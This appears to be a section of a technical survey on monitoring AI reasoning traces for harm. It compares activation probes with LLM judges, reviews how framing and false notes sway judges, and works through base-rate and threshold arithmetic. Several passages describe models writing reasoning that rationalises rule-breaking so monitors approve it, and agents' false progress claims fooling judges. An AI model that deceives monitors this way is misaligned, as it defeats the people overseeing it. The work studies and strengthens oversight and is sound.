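### Gemini probes on inputs of up to a million tokens

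Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on much longer texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs and set the thresholds on short inputs too.

The long test prompts combined short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones had a similar structure, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

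| Detector | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
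| Attention weighting, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first two rules missed nearly all the long attacks, as we would expect from the invented example. The paper says attention weighting fails differently, by flagging too much on long inputs. But in the paper's results, attention weighting raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

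MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several scoring heads. Each head gives every token its own score v, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

score = highest v from head 1 + … + highest v from head H

MultiMax probes almost eliminated missed attacks on long inputs, but their false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short coding prompts to 7.8% on long ones. With 20 heads, the false alarm rate reached 82.1%, perhaps because each head adds another maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some MultiMax probes also varied widely between training runs. A higher threshold for long inputs might have removed some of these false alarms, so the table may not show MultiMax's best performance.

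The other new design applies attention weighting inside a sliding window of ten tokens:

window score = sum of (weight × score) over the window / sum of weights over the window

The highest window score becomes the score of the whole text. Filler outside the window appears in neither sum, so it can't dilute a harmful passage inside it. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. The same trained probe did about as well with the MultiMax rule, missing 1.7% of the attacks and falsely flagging 1.9% of the harmless prompts. MultiMax's false alarms therefore depend heavily on how the researchers trained the probe.

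Training on long inputs also fixed ordinary attention weighting, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Changing the aggregation rule achieves a similar result with far fewer resources.

Among the prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed no larger a share of long attacks than of short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.4% to 55.4%. A capable general model can therefore resist extreme dilution, at least when the target is an attack request surrounded by source code. The rolling-mean probe's lead over Flash on long attacks is less certain because it appears to rest on few misses. The percentages fit a test of 231 attacks, of which the probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14.

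Kramár and colleagues rank detectors by a combined error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses. The mean has a lower combined error than the moving average (6.2% against 8.6%), even though the mean misses 99% of long attacks and the moving average misses 2%. A heavy penalty on false alarms makes sense for a service with millions of harmless users, but a low combined error doesn't mean that a probe finds short harmful passages.

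The study tested users' inputs only for cyber misuse and did not test reasoning traces. A request for an attack probably differs more from the surrounding code than a harmful passage differs from the rest of a trace about the same request.

### When the whole conversation matters

The best rule for combining token scores depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and got nearly the opposite ranking. Attention weighting, the mean and a rule that weights tokens by their own scores did best. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues but worse overall. The last token's score alone did consistently badly.

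These probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, so a rule that relies on the highest-scoring words discards useful evidence. The same might be true of a trace that builds up a harmful plan over many ordinary-looking sentences. The Gemini results are the better guide when a long trace contains only two harmful sentences.

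GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the six test datasets, most of which contained real text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model baseline found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone if a false alarm directly affects the user. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers removed examples that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous.

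### Locating misuse in agents' traces

The most relevant results for long traces come from the Iris Cyber Probe, which scores every token of an AI agent's session, including users' requests and the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI built the probe for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026).

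The probe condenses the 5,120 activations at one layer into 64 features, then updates a memory of 128 numbers at each token. The memory works somewhat like moving averages, except that the averaging weight α changes with the token. The probe calculates the harm score from this memory, so the score can reflect both the current token and earlier ones.

A language model divided the training conversations into about a million chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. The test set has 6,282 traces with a median length of 19,200 tokens. The researchers set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set.

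| Detector | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces found | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3, prompted judge | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The new probe beats Kimi K3 by only 1.5 points on whole traces but by 20 points on chunks, so its main advantage is in locating harm. Part of its lead on chunks comes from flagging more harmless chunks. But the probe also did better on a measure that covers all false-alarm rates up to 10%, scoring 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the probe was trained on labels produced the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 was not.

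How finely the training data is labelled greatly affects how well a probe locates harm. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one had a label for each chunk and the other had a single label for each trace. In one pair, the chunk-labelled probe scored 0.863 on the same scale at finding harmful chunks in the model's own output, while the trace-labelled probe scored 0.614. The trace-labelled probe was slightly better at judging whole traces (0.958 to 0.947). A probe can therefore learn to recognise harmful traces without learning where the harm is.

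The probe flags a trace if its highest token score is above the threshold. Using the maximum usually causes false alarms, so training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, including harmless chunks, which lowers the scores most likely to cause them. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, the probe falsely flagged 0.56%. Many of those sessions were probably easier than the validation traces, which the researchers describe as challenging.

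The probe raised its first flag inside the first harmful chunk in 56% of the 2,828 harmful traces, before that chunk in 10% and after it in 28%. It missed the other 6%. These figures include harmful requests from users, so they don't measure how soon the probe would flag harm that first appears in the reasoning.

In harmful traces, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in harmless traces. When the researchers read some of these chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. Information the probe retained from an earlier harmful request may also have raised its scores for the harmless text that followed. Human labels for a random sample of the flagged chunks would show how much each explanation contributes.

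The test is limited as evidence about reasoning traces in two ways. Its results for the model's output combine reasoning with answers and tool calls, and one chunk can contain both reasoning and the action that follows. The test also excluded chunks that the labelling procedure couldn't settle, which probably removed many borderline passages.

### Scores over the course of a trace

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* does focus on reasoning, but its probes predict whether the final answer will be harmful. The study covers seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its probes turn the activations at several layers into new features and keep the highest value of each feature so far:

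feature at token t = highest value of that feature in tokens 1 to t

The features can only rise, but some count towards harm and others against it, so the harm score can go up or down.

The study measures performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. On one test set, the average AUROC was 92.5% for probes that kept the highest values, 91.3% for those that averaged over tokens and 72.0% for those that used only the last token. The last-token score, which ranges from 0 to 1, also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a monitor that checked it only once would often get a misleading result.

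DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted as a judge, had an AUROC of 68.5% to 87.8%, depending on which model wrote the traces. The comparison favours the probes because the judge read only the trace, while the probes also had the activations from the user's prompt. Another weakness is that the labels came from WildGuard, which had an F1 of only about 70% on answers in *TRACE*.

The researchers then trained a second classifier on the shape of each score curve, including its average, trend and final value. This helped most where the original probe did badly. AUROC rose by an average of 21.7 points in the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where it was originally below 70%.

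For harm, the most useful features described where the score ended up, and performance improved gradually as the classifier received more of the trace. Such features help predict whether the answer will be harmful, but they could miss a harmful passage in the trace. In the earlier example about mace, the score might rise as the model describes how to conceal the spray, then fall as it decides to refuse. A classifier that relied on the final score would correctly predict a safe answer but overlook the instructions. The score's peak might reveal them, but testing this would require traces in which people have marked the harmful passages.

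The study also looked at harmful answers that follow a trace with no visible harm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, both kinds of classifier caught only about 40% of these answers, but this shows that activations can reveal something the text doesn't.

### Access, changing data and unexplained scores

A probe needs a model's activations, which only those running the model can access. An outsider with the raw trace can feed it through an open-weight model and probe that model instead. Alfano and colleagues did something similar when they ran traces written by other models through Beam. Probing this way saves much less computation, because a second model has to process the whole trace.

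Probes can also fail on data that differ from their training examples. At a stricter threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe found 92.1% of harmful traces from the researchers' simulated attacks but 72.7% of those from real deployments. The rolling-mean Gemini probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports one far worse result, for a probe on Gemma-4-12B. Its AUROC was 86.2% on test data from its training collection, but 30.7% on Aegis, another safety dataset. An AUROC below 50% means harmless cases usually scored higher than harmful ones. Retraining only the classifier that takes the score curve as input, with examples from Aegis, raised the AUROC on Aegis to 93.3%. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, but the original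 probe used it incorrectly.

A few labelled examples from a new setting can be enough to improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues saw gains after adding 32, and with more examples their probes outperformed the best prompted model. But a team can't collect the right examples until it knows that the data have changed, so it still needs people to check some of the traces that the probe doesn't flag.

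Even an accurate probe only shows which tokens scored highly, so a reviewer still has to work out what is wrong with them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a more readable alternative that uses individual neurons, chosen partly by the passages that activate them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

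Another approach translates the activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training, but training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. A reviewer could use a description as a lead but would still need to check it against the trace.

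Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey argues that work on activations has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That concern applies less to harmful passages, because they are written in the trace, where a text-based detector can read them.

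## When the trace's own framing sways the judge

A detector that reads a harmful passage also reads the model's argument for writing it. The model may have written that the user is probably a researcher, that the information is public anyway, or that it has weighed the risks and can continue. HarmThoughts labels justifications and disclaimers separately, but a judge that gives one verdict has to weigh them together with the harmful text. The argument may lead the judge to clear a passage that it would otherwise have flagged.

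### Context and framing

Some of the text around a passage should change the verdict. "Leave the mixture in a closed container overnight" is harmless in a bread recipe and harmful in instructions for making a poison. The nearby sentences that show which one a reader would be making are context. Framing presents content as acceptable or unacceptable without changing it. A statement that the poison instructions are for a safety course is framing, because a reader can still follow them.

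One way to check whether a sentence is framing is to delete it and ask whether a reader could still do the same thing with the rest of the trace. If so, the sentence is framing. This check is harder to apply when a policy allows only some people to receive certain information. Under such a policy, proof that the user is a pharmacist is context, while an unsupported assumption in the trace that the user is one is closer to framing.

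### Fluent reasoning and wrong answers

The most systematic evidence on how reasoning affects judges concerns correctness, not harm. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had four models answer factual questions and maths problems, 500 from each of four datasets. Ten judges then decided whether each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning that led to it.

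The table shows the error rates of six of the judges on Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Of these answers, 23.2% were correct. The paper reports each kind of error as a share of all answers, which is converted here to a share of the wrong or correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
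|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The first three judges, which Tu and colleagues class as weak, accepted far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. The strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% largely because most of the answers were wrong. If half had been correct, the same error rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

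A weak judge can also score well when most of the answers it grades are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 94% of the answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B was shown the reasoning, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 99% of all answers.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is mistaken.

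To test the effect of fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left the answers unchanged. As judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the answers before the insertion, 61% with the statements at the start of the reasoning, and 86% with them at the end. For GPT-4o, the rates were 49%, 18%, and 39%. A judge might reasonably treat irrelevant statements as a sign of confusion, but DeepSeek-V3.1 overreacted, accepting no more than 2% of the answers wherever the statements appeared, when about 45% were correct.

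Judges of harm may depend less on the surrounding argument than judges of factual answers do, because they can read any usable instructions directly in the text. A judge that doesn't know the answer to a factual question has little to rely on except the reasoning.

### Reasoning that excuses a harmful answer

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) is closer to the problem of harmful traces. Howe and Carroll trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to comply with harmful requests, then told it to follow a set of safety principles. The model increasingly ignored the principles and wrote reasoning that reinterpreted them to fit what it was doing. They saw the same pattern with two choices unrelated to harmful requests, one of which was between a small reward now and a larger one later. For each choice, they trained one model towards each option and told it to prefer the other.

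A copy of the model without this training then served as a monitor, judging whether each answer followed the principles. As training went on, the monitor more often flagged an answer when it read the answer alone but approved the same answer when it also read the reasoning. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as monitor, this happened on at most 2 of about 60 answers.

The count could have risen without the reasoning becoming more persuasive, because the model broke the principles more often as training went on, giving the monitor more violations to miss. Howe and Carroll also report only the cases in which reading the reasoning made the verdict worse, and they ran each experiment once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Finally, the monitor was judging the answer, and it might treat a harmful passage inside the reasoning differently.

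### Flip rates and the noise floor

A cleaner test keeps the text being judged fixed and changes only what surrounds it. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short fixed texts before or after 600 model replies from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, half of them harmful and half refusals. Six kinds of framing made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

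Each judge assessed every reply with and without the framing, so the comparison is paired. The main measure counts only new mistakes:

flip rate = correct verdicts that become wrong with framing / correct verdicts without framing

GPT-4o-mini, for example, labeled 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. One kind of framing changed 58 of those verdicts to "safe", a flip rate of 19.9%.

A judge can also change its verdict by chance. The noise floor measures how often this happens when the text stays the same:

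noise floor = replies that receive mixed verdicts over three identical runs / all replies judged three times

DeepSeek-Chat's highest flip rate was 3.5%, below its noise floor of 4.8%, so the test gives no evidence that framing affected it. The comparison is slightly too strict, because the noise floor is based on three independent runs, which disagree 1.5 times as often as two, while a flip compares only two verdicts. Adjusting for this lowers DeepSeek-Chat's floor to 3.2%, about the same as its highest flip rate.

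A judge's noise floor can be above zero even when its temperature is set to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from its output. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, repeated the same comparisons with 11 safety judges at that setting. Between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed, partly because servers group incoming requests differently between runs.

The direction of the changes also helps show whether they are random, because random changes should go both ways about equally often. In GPT-4o-mini's worst case, the verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe" for 58 replies and from "safe" to "unsafe" for only 2.

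### Different weaknesses in different judges

The table gives the highest flip rate for each of the eight judges Zhou and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-mini appears twice because they gave it two sets of instructions.

| Judge | Noise floor | Highest flip rate, harmful replies | Highest flip rate, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
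| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The list of refusal phrases only matches keywords, so adding one sentence made it call every refusal unsafe. Most of the language models barely changed their verdicts, with two exceptions. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a brief refusal came before the harmful text, and Llama Guard 4 did worst when the text was presented as educational. The educational framing flipped only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. A trace can easily contain both kinds of framing, since models often start to refuse and then give reasons to help.

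Some of the added texts made a claim as well as setting a tone, and a new claim arguably changes the content, so Zhou and colleagues report the two groups separately. Framing that added a claim flipped 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with 2.1% and 1.7% for framing that only set a tone. The tone-only rates are above both judges' noise floors, but no single tone-only framing produced a clear shift towards error after correction for the number of tests.

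Framing sometimes improved the verdicts. A moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had previously missed, without missing any it had caught before. A judge may associate disapproval with dangerous material, which would help it catch real instructions surrounded by warnings but would also make it more likely to wrongly flag a model that is only explaining a refusal.

The flips were also concentrated in certain topics. The worst framing for each judge flipped roughly a third to a half of the verdicts on disinformation, but none on malware. GPT-4o-mini's zero is uncertain because it is based on only 17 malware replies. But if framing blends in better with prose than with code, it is more likely to sway judges of reasoning traces, which are mostly prose.

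People checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as mistakes by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled the reply a refusal even though it contained usable harmful material.

Framing may still affect gpt-oss-safeguard, despite its low flip rate. Wu and colleagues describe an unsafe trace in TRACE that the guard passed, apparently because of the trace's creative-writing framing. They inferred the cause from the guard's explanation, which is weak evidence because a judge's explanation can omit what swayed it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels saying who had written a text swayed the judges, but their explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

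The results from Zhou and colleagues may not carry over to long traces. They used single replies from older models, and about 60% of those replies stop mid-sentence. The framing was also a few sentences at most. A long trace can contain hundreds of words of argument about the specific request, which might persuade a judge more than a fixed sentence would, or might give the judge more signs that something is wrong.

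### Style without an argument

Changing only the style of a harmful text can also make it harder to detect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched those for the originals 99% to 100% of the time.

The story style caused the most misses. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but its false alarms rose from six to nine. The list style slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers. These numbers are small, and a rewrite can blur a detail without changing the human label, so this test isolates style less well than one that adds text to an unchanged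 reply.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges which of two replies was safer. When the two were identical except for an added apology, the correct verdict was a tie, but the judges' net preference for the apologetic version reached 98%. This design exaggerates the problem, because even a slight preference decides the result when nothing else differs. When the replies came from different models, adding an apology to one model's replies shifted its win rate by at most 15 points. One judge, Command R, preferred replies without the apology.

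### Newer judges and outside opinions

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the order of the options no longer biased any of the five 2026 judges it tested, although length still affected all five.

Judges that can check the evidence themselves still give too much weight to a stated verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. A false note attributed to an expert reviewer overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, most of these reversals happened after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion.

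The note had about half as much effect when it appeared inside the agent's record as when it came with the judge's instructions. This is reassuring for reasoning traces, because their framing is always inside the text under review. Telling the judge that the agent had made a certain kind of error also swayed the judge much more than asking it to check for one.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

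A judge's instructions can matter as much as the framing in the text. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the same instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to replies from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

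Some versions had the judge assess individual claims, others had it assess the whole reply, and some gave it an expert persona. These choices mattered less than ordinary rewording. Three versions that were the same in these respects could still differ by up to 20.1 points on the same model's replies.

Most of the variation probably comes from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test set and had a range of 39.6 points. The range was 4.3 points for chemical and biological harm, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. A team looking for dangerous instructions therefore has less reason to worry than the overall figure suggests. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version was right.

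### Telling the judge to ignore framing

Researchers have tried several ways to make judges less sensitive to framing, but have rarely tested them on harmful reasoning traces. The table shows where they tested each one.

| Remedy | Harmful replies | Agents' traces, judged for success | Harm in reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-only instructions or a warning | Yes | Yes | Only with other changes |
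| Withholding the reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording evidence before the verdict | No | Yes | No |
| Judges from different developers | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated scoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longer thinking by the judge | No | Yes | No |

Better instructions produced the largest improvement. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini already had general instructions to judge content instead of tone, with a warning that a refusal might precede harmful details. Shorter instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content cut its worst flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

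The improvement doesn't seem to have come from flagging more of everything. Judging by the published percentages, GPT-4o-mini flagged roughly one unframed refusal in eight under either set of instructions, and some of those did contain harmful material.

The closest test on reasoning traces comes from Li and colleagues, who changed the judge's instructions. The change helped three general models and hurt Gemma 3. The new instructions tell the judge to ignore educational or hypothetical framing, but they also change the definition of harm and the analysis steps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring framing.

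*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested a warning on longer material, 800 records of AI agents at work on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. False claims of progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o wrongly accepted failed tasks by 27 percentage points. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced that increase to 18 points. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the warning reduced the increase from 7.5 points to 3. The judges also recognised fewer real successes when warned, so the warning partly just made them stricter. In harm detection, a stricter judge would raise more false alarms.

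A warning can also make a judge ignore information that would have helped. When Brown and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to any stated verdict, the share of its correct verdicts that a false note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of its wrong verdicts that a true note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. The warning would still help a judge that is right 80% of the time and always receives a note contradicting its verdict. In every 100 verdicts, the notes would overturn 14.4 correct ones and fix 6 wrong ones without the warning, compared with 4 and 2.4 with it.

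### Removing the argument

Withholding the reasoning keeps the judge from adopting its arguments. This is simple when the judge is assessing an answer, but it also removes useful evidence. In *Gaming the Judge*, the share of real successes that judges recognised fell by up to about 13 percentage points without the reasoning.

When the trace itself is under review, a program could extract the suspicious passage and send it to a second judge that sees only the passage and the user's question. This would remove the framing, but it would also remove some of the context, as splitting a trace into windows does. The model that selects the passage would still read the framing and could leave out the harmful part.

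Another approach makes the judge commit to its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries by quoting evidence for each criterion, scoring the summaries using only those notes, and then ranking them. The judges couldn't change their notes once they began scoring. Misleading labels about who had written the summaries affected these judgments much less than they did when judges chose directly.

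Brown and colleagues tried a looser version with judges that checked agents' work, requiring a specific piece of evidence for each criterion. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. Locking the notes before scoring may be what matters, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. For traces, the notes could be exact quotations of possible harmful passages, which a program can check against the text.

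### Combining judges

Judges have different weaknesses, so a panel of judges from several developers could outvote one misled by the framing. The brief refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but at most 3.5% for each of the three general judges from other developers. Zhou and colleagues suggest panels but didn't test them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested panels of judges, and the best panel combined three judges chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it. A team can choose judges this way only if it has already measured how each one responds to framing.

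Judges also tend to fail on the same items. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared general language models with models fine-tuned to return decisions. Differences between items explained about 40% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped, and the items prone to flips were largely the same for both kinds of judge (a correlation of 0.95). Judges on a panel can therefore have different average flip rates and still be wrong together on the hardest items.

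### Asking again or thinking longer

Repeated scoring helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If a judge is wrong about a text with probability p on each independent run, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

When p is 20%, voting lowers the error rate to about 10%. When p is 90%, voting raises it to 97%.

Most of the errors caused by framing recurred when the judge was run again. In GPT-4o-mini's worst case, taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. Its verdict flipped on all three runs for 11.9% of replies, compared with 12.3% on a single run. Disagreement between runs could still serve as a warning for GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts disagreed on 10% of framed replies, up from 0.5% without framing, but not for Llama Guard 4.

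Voting also had limited success on the agents' traces in *Gaming the Judge*. When the reasoning made false claims of progress, GPT-4o's false acceptances rose by nearly 93% with 4 votes and by 84% with 32, apparently relative to its usual error rate. Longer thinking helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, reducing the increase from about 36% with a budget of 1,000 tokens to 22% with 8,000. When the reasoning only sounded more confident, the benefit faded at larger budgets.

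More reasoning doesn't help if it only justifies the judge's first impression. According to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), developers train reasoning guards on explanations that support the correct label, which teaches the guards to write explanations that agree with the verdict they would have given anyway. If the explanation and the first verdict agree at least 99% of the time, the explanation can correct at most 1% of wrong first verdicts. False notes also misled the two Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' study somewhat more often when the judges investigated for longer, although harder cases might explain both the longer investigations and the mistakes.

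Still, framing affected gpt-oss-safeguard least in the test by Zhou and colleagues, and that judge also had the most room to reason. It could write up to 4,000 tokens, while the general judges could write only 16, barely enough for a verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost as well on harmful replies within 16 tokens, so a judge can resist short framing without writing out its reasoning first.

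## Thresholds, rare harm and the cost of checking every trace

Benchmarks of reasoning traces usually have harmful and harmless examples in similar numbers. In ordinary traffic, perhaps one trace in a thousand contains harm. When harm is that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more wrong flags than correct ones.

### A thousand harmful traces in a million

Suppose 1,000 of a million traces contain harm, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 800 of them, but it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless traces. Only 800 of its 50,750 flags are right, so its precision is 1.6%. In general,

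precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In the next table, recall stays at 80% while the false-alarm rate falls. The last two columns show how long people would need to read every flagged trace at 250 words a minute. A short trace has about 1,120 words, roughly the average in HarmThoughts, and a long one has 32,768.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Hours, short traces | Hours, long traces |
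|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.6% | 3,806 | 110,863 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% | 809 | 23,571 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44.5% | 135 | 3,930 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88.9% | 68 | 1,966 |

Reviewing flagged long traces would take more than 50 full-time reviewers a year at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only two at 0.1%. Precision reaches 50% when the false-alarm rate is about equal to recall times the base rate, which is 0.08% here. If harm were ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower for the same precision.

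Few published results come close to that. At a 0.1% base rate, even YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces in TRACE, would have a precision of about 0.5%, and its F1 would drop from 84% to about 1%.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because some of the safe traces in TRACE respond to unsafe prompts and are probably harder to classify than everyday ones. At the same base rate, the Iris Cyber Probe would have a precision of 1.7% with the false-alarm rate from its main test, but 14% with the much lower rate from harmless coding sessions, assuming recall is the same in both cases. A team therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

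Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many traces. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless traces, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless traces with no false alarms. According to *LongGuard*, the expanded ReasoningShield test set has 1,238 safe traces, less than half that number.

### Choosing a threshold

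Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false-alarm rate. The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The next table compares three settings of a hypothetical detector on the same million traces. Its last three columns give the weighted error total, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cost, miss = 10 | Cost, miss = 100 | Cost, miss = 1,000 |
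|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 4,999 | 40,999 | 400,999 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 11,990 | 29,990 | 209,990 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 50,450 | 54,950 | 99,950 |

Each setting has the lowest value in one of the three columns. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more harmful traces and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 45 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low adds 266 false alarms for each extra catch. The low threshold is therefore worth using only if a miss is more than 266 times as bad as a false alarm.

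If the detector gives a reliable probability of harm, the same reasoning applies to a single trace. Flagging is worthwhile when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

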